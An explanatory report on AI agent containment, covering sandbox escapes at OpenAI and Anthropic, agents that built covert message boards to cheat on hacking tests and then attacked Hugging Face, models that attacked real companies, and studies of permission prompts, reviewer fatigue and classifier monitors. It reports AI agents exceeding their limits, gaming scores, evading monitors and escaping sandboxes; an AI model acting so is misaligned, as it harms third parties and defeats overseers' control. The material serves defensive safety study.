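OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A sandbox can restrict an agent in four ways. The agent sees only the files placed inside the sandbox, so it cannot delete others by mistake. Programs that the agent starts run under the same restrictions and cannot interfere with programs outside. The sandbox blocks all network connections or allows only a few. Its owner keeps passwords and keys elsewhere, so the agent cannot find them by searching the sandbox's files.

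The agent at PocketOS needed both a key and a network route to Railway to delete the production database, so removing either would have stopped it. A saved sign-in also counts as a key. An OpenAI agent got into health websites run by the Australian government, and the government began investigating in September 2026. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt that incident offline, the five models they tested used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

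Most useful agents need access to outside services. An engineer can place a small program between the agent and the service instead of connecting them directly. When the agent asks to add a web domain, for example, this intermediary checks that the request is on a short list of permitted operations, attaches the key, forwards the request and returns the result. At PocketOS, an intermediary that held the broad token but accepted only domain changes would have blocked the deletion, provided that the agent could not find the token or reach Railway by another route. The intermediary could also enforce rate and value limits.

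But an intermediary has more access than the agent it serves. If it has a flaw, or accepts more kinds of request than its designer realised, the agent can gain some of that access.

### Upkeep

Sandboxes can also save users time. Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command, but it can skip many of these prompts when the command cannot affect anything outside a sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. The figure does not measure harm, but constant interruptions are a common reason people switch a control off.

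Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, a programmer might allow connections to a library's website so that an agent can download code, then allow a database connection the next day so that it can run tests. Each exception lets somebody finish a job, but removing it later doesn't help anyone meet a deadline and may break something. Exceptions can therefore accumulate and weaken the sandbox even if nobody turns it off.

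### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

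Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had found three intrusions. In August, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as severe.

| Model | What happened outside the test | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
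|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth; the model had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
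| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Unlike the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, this left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. The January incident came to light about seven months later.

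The false statement about the internet probably made matters worse, because a model told it is offline has reason to assume that a real company's server is simulated. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this operational failure. In September it revised that view, because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had taken harmful actions to finish a narrow task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs of a real network, it generally still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

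These findings matter for choosing a model, but they don't weaken the case for a sandbox. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Its tests of other safeguards point the same way. One set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. A closed network connection cannot be talked round like this. (New monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour reliably.)

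### OpenAI and Hugging Face

At OpenAI, the sandboxes had no general internet access, but the agents could install software packages from a shared internal service that downloaded them from the internet. This service was an intermediary of the kind described above, and it turned out to allow much more than downloads.

In May 2026, agents in separate sandboxes began leaving each other messages on this service during training, and later that month one agent reached the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both, but when heavy agent activity took the service down in early July, the people who handled the outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and had reached the internet again.

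The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

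The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and it connected that activity to the breach the next day.

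OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of this behaviour while investigating it. OpenAI also found that an agent was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tasks when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both companies had relaxed their safeguards to measure what the models could do, which left them more dependent on the sandbox, and the sandbox failed in both cases.

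### The message-board test

To test whether the agents' cooperation at OpenAI could happen elsewhere, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, the use of an unassigned channel, because an offline test cannot reproduce the flaws in OpenAI's systems. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in separate containers on a closed network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board. Nobody had told the agents to use it, and no rule forbade it.

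Eleven of the 35 stuck agents posted a request for their key, the first one 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same line listed a mirror (a copy that agents could read but not change) instead of the board. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

The researchers then tried a written rule against messaging other workers. In that run, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway, a larger share than without the rule. The two runs are not a fair comparison, because the run with the rule also included a sentence about scoring that could have made the agents more persistent.

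No agent obtained its key, since none of the agents that held the keys opened the board. The test also differs from the OpenAI incident in that its configuration pointed to a board, whereas OpenAI's agents made one out of a service intended for something else. Removing an advertised channel may be enough for a small model that isn't looking for one, but a more capable agent may find or build its own. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of sandboxes altogether. Where agents need software packages, giving each sandbox its own read-only copy would follow that advice, though the copies would take up storage and need regular updates.

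### Tighter containment and a second failure

Both companies stopped some work while they made repairs. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other changes. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and redesigned the network so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all training and tests in which models of GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

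OpenAI published this account on 18 August. On 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox while training on a search task. The sandbox should have sent the agent's requests to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent instead found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. The agent ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

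OpenAI's written argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but detection did not lead to a prompt stop. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and test the containment further.

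OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also uses its strongest models to attack the containment, and is automating these tests to run continually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups what the attacking agents found into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. The same kinds of failure led to the summer's incidents. The results suggest that no single boundary is safe to rely on.

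OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the fix for the failed shutdown, a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. The second feature is especially useful because a failure in the system now halts the work instead of letting it continue unsupervised.

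However, the 35 seconds start only once someone decides to halt the agent. If noticing a breach took 15 minutes, as it may have in September, the agent would still be online for about that long. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI automatically stops a training job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which shortens part of the delay in the most obvious case. Even with an instant decision, 35 seconds would have been too long to save PocketOS's database. A fast halt is most useful against long campaigns like the one at Hugging Face.

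Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had added a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) that checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

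Anthropic also asked outside testers of its unreleased models under reduced safeguards to follow new rules. By default, a test environment should have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model. Testers should keep the key for that connection outside the environment and check the configuration before every evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution, because stuck agents tend to look for workarounds. Instructions should forbid internet access rather than claim there is none. The configuration check would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment before the first model found it.

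### What agents lose offline

A stored copy of the web lacks any page that nobody saved, and it can't accept a booking or reply to a message. An agent trained on it therefore gets less practice with the live services that users will want it to operate. Tests that use a stored copy are also less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its own cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and used that access to act against real systems and people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations.

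Offline tests are also harder to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave the same way on the real internet, or they might have acted only because they correctly judged that nobody could get hurt. A sealed test cannot easily show which explanation is right, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the result.

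Ordinary companies face a simpler version of this problem. A programming agent can do much of its work offline and hand over the result for someone to check, but an agent that issues refunds has to reach the payment system. Its owner can only restrict that connection, by routing requests through an intermediary and limiting how often the agent issues refunds and for how much.

### Whether the stricter rules have lasted

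OpenAI's August measures failed less than five weeks after it announced them, when the agent found a gap in them. No one is known to have loosened them to save time, which is how such measures usually erode. OpenAI then tightened the rules again, and its training was still offline in mid-November. That is encouraging, but it covers only a few weeks soon after two embarrassing failures, when support for strict rules is likely to be strongest.

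Labs will face pressure to relax these restrictions because monitoring takes computing power, the restrictions delay research, and agents cannot practise some tasks offline. Anthropic's August rules already allow exceptions. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. This condition is sensible, but it replaces a closed connection with a monitor and depends on people judging honestly how good the monitor is.

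Anthropic has already seen similar errors of judgement in a related control, an automated review that looks for tasks that reward cheating in the environments where it trains models. Human reviewers dismissed some of its warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

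At both companies, the organisation that wants faster research also decides how strict the sandbox should be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so somebody would at least have to write down a reason for each exception. Outside checks have been narrower. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour in July but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR's later agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators.

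## Claude Code's permission prompts: how well people review

Unlike a sandbox, an approval gate works only if a person picks out the dangerous request among many harmless ones. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, a simulated user who never tired did this perfectly. The best evidence on real people comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic has published usage data and run a large experiment on reviewers.

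Originally, Claude Code could read a project's files freely but asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could tell it to stop asking about a type of command, write a rule that allowed some commands in advance, or turn off every prompt with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting.

### How users removed the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Neither account explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may reflect a change in method or in who was still using prompts.

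The number of actions that people no longer review is more worrying. According to Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of this increase is just people discovering the settings. In August, Anthropic reported that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

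Standing rules removed more prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5 per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files, read keys and contact other computers. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

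### Whether experienced users still supervise

Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's data. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against rules that would make people approve every action, and would rather ask whether they can monitor the agent and intervene.

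Interrupting the agent is real supervision, but it serves a different purpose from approving its actions. A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

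An interruption also comes after the action has started. It can stop a long programming job that is heading in the wrong direction, but it can't save a database that is deleted in nine seconds, as PocketOS's was. Interrupting is therefore a different form of oversight for slow mistakes, but a weaker one for fast, irreversible mistakes.

Some people who stop approving each action don't watch the agent either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 40.2 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 52.3 per cent said they check the result at the end. Checking the result can miss a lot because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects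 of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it writes. For example, a programmer could check every line of a finished program without learning that the agent had deleted a database.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A 97 per cent approval rate could come from either careful or careless reviewers. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 995, or 99.5 per cent, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000. The two would be hard to tell apart in usage data, particularly since people also refuse harmless commands they find unnecessary. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

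These two reviewers differ in their false negative rate, the share of dangerous requests they let through, which is zero for the first and 100 per cent for the second. Measuring it requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

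The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, a setting in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Adding reviewers like these as a second check would have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943.

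Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers who got through that many prompts may have been quick clickers from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue cannot explain most of the misses. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have been reading them even at the start.

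The testers may also not have cared, because they had no customers or files of their own at risk and deleting something from a test project does little harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers guarding a live database would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, though nobody can tell from this study how many more. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

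Anthropic also had a product to promote, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. The announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Willison (2026) accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent. He wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

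Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4 per cent. These users had something to lose, so one objection to the experiment does not apply here. But they had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. A model also graded the harm, and the analysis left out unflagged sessions.

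### What reviewers say and what prompts show

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. When a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely. People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, and these were volunteers with an interest in the subject. Even so, a third admitted that they had become less careful over time.

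The interviews suggest why. One developer, imagining a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and shouldn't count as a preference. A tool that learned from past clicks could permanently allow actions that a developer approved only because they were tired.

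Even an attentive reviewer may have too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear (some reports involved both). Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent.

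In one example, a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt shows a dense chain of shell commands, only one of which makes the change, and includes an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. A short prompt can be just as opaque, because "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

Because some prompts are opaque, some dangerous requests would get past even a reviewer who read every word, though this doesn't explain why the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. We can't tell from the reports how often careful reviewers would miss such requests, since people rarely file a report when a prompt prevents the loss of a file. Faults in the software around the model were more common than failures of review, contributing to 218 of the 290 reports.

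### Plans and commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much better they catch danger in plans. But it does show that users will read and disagree when the question makes sense to them.

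A plan is easier to judge than a command because it explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user sees it before the work begins, when changes are easy to make. Prompts to approve commands contain less information and can interrupt the user dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans.

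However, approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, probably wouldn't have appeared in any plan. Reviewing plans could replace many routine prompts, but an unplanned deletion would still need its own prompt.

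### When asking more often makes oversight less safe

If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt uses some that a dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each request beyond C lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20 per cent.

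Suppose C is 50, an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and every twentieth action is dangerous. If the gate sends all 200 for review, the reviewer is certain to catch actions 20 and 40. The chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 80 per cent at action 60, 40 per cent at action 80 and 20 per cent for each of the last six. On average, the reviewer catches 4.4 of the 10. The table compares this with three ways of sending fewer actions for review, using invented figures for how well a filter selects them.

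| What the gate asks about | Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | Caught | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| The 50 that a good filter rates riskiest | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Only the 10 it rates riskiest | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 chosen at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Asking the reviewer about only a quarter of the actions cuts the number of missed dangerous actions from 5.6 to 2, provided that the filter selects well. If it selects at random, the reviewer stays fresh, but more dangerous actions get through than with checking everything, because most of them are never reviewed.

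Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions, and a language model rated their risk. The safest policy sent 64 to 72 per cent of them to the reviewer, depending on the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, that policy let through 22 per cent of the dangerous actions, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw everything.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. When the gate passed 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the gate passed only 26 per cent, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

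These results are simulated and follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan makes clear. The model also greatly overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs. If the reviewer in the worked example performed like Anthropic's testers, catching 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, they would catch an average of 0.74 of the 10 dangerous actions when asked about everything. The good filter would nearly double this to 1.36, but more than eight would still get through. Fewer prompts will not make an approval gate effective unless people also become much better at judging the ones that remain.

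### Fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either asking them about each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought back the prompts that the rules could have reduced, and then explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

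Collecting the decisions into one review is more promising. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, much as Cordon does. The user sees which files actually changed instead of guessing from a command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99 per cent), and users had to respond less often. In 11 other tasks, a command had hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads something sensitive, because a read can't be undone. It covers only files, so it could not have held back a request to Railway.

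Anthropic's answer is to let a classifier make most of the decisions. But the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so the prompts for those changes need to be good.

### Consequences in place of commands

A good prompt would explain what will happen if the user approves. For the deletion at PocketOS, it could have warned that the production database and its backups would disappear at once, instead of showing an operation name and an identifier. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, and how.

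*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 80 volunteers making 960 decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. Like the Slack message in Cordon's example, the request looks harmless on its own. The most developed prompt shows the user's original restriction above an explanation that the attachment contains material from the raw rows.

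| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the stated consequence, is uncertain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Each version had only 20 participants.

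The conditions were also unusually favourable. Each person made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious, so nobody had the chance to fall into the habit of approving. Even with the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The software that writes the explanations can also miss violations. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, and a user would get no useful warning about the rest.

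Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a working day, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Few developers would accept that for long, so detailed prompts are practical only for a small number of important actions.

### Planted test cases

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses one, the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Canaries measure how many dangerous requests get through, which the approval rate does not. The planted command must never run, as in Anthropic's study.

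Canaries may become more useful as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to intervene. If an agent makes a dangerous request only once a year, a reviewer may never have seen one before, and a monthly canary would give them some practice.

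Testing reviewers with canaries is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the gate. Reviewers who know that their score depends on canaries may learn to recognise them without reviewing real requests more carefully. Each canary also adds another prompt to review.

Canaries also depend on someone other than the reviewer to run the test and act on the result. Mitchell and colleagues advise separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's actions are approved. A developer working alone with Claude Code is both the reviewer and the person who benefits, and has a deadline to meet and a setting that turns the prompts off.

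## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the human approver

Auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to replace most of the approval prompts that a hurried developer would turn off. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex, two other programming agents, now have similar modes.

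### From proposed action to decision

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. In auto mode, the agent could read and search the project's files without any check, because reading changes nothing. It could also run commands that match a narrow rule the user had already written, such as one that allows the project's tests. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

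Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, since the user can review and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits to files outside that folder.

In the logged case, the agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides, and the second decision is final. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

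After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead.

The default rules cover several of the disasters described so far. They block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, searches for usable credentials, and "terraform destroy", the command that deleted DataTalks.Club's database. Users can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user asks.

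### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. One of Anthropic's monitors failed this way in the Mythos 5 incident.

Claude Code also removes tool output from the classifier's input, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious.

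Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier became worse at catching agents that overreached when its input included the agent's messages and the tool outputs. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

However, the classifier often cannot check the facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It can also be unclear what a user has consented to. Alexey Grigorev agreed to "terraform destroy" after his agent suggested it, and a classifier that received only a "yes" could not determine what he had agreed to. It would probably have blocked the command and saved his database, but it would also have blocked the same command for a user who understood it. By August, Anthropic had begun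 to give the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### The March results

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
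|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A second check of the actions caught by the first filter cuts the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions blocked, from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it lets through some dangerous actions that the first filter had caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

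Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine cases. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent for the true rate. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they are not a random sample and leave out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first filter, which may make the result look better than it would on new ones.

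The number of dangerous actions that pass also depends on how often the agent attempts them. If N actions reach the classifier, a share d of them are dangerous and the classifier misses a share m of those, the expected number that pass is

N × d × m

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, it lets through 1.7 of them on average, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3. If 100 are dangerous, it lets through 17 on average, with an interval of about 9 to 30. Anthropic's tests do not measure how common dangerous actions are, so a company cannot use the 17 per cent figure alone to estimate how much harm to expect.

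In the first case, the classifier blocks about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are needless. This makes it hard to judge a classifier by how often it blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would also have a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

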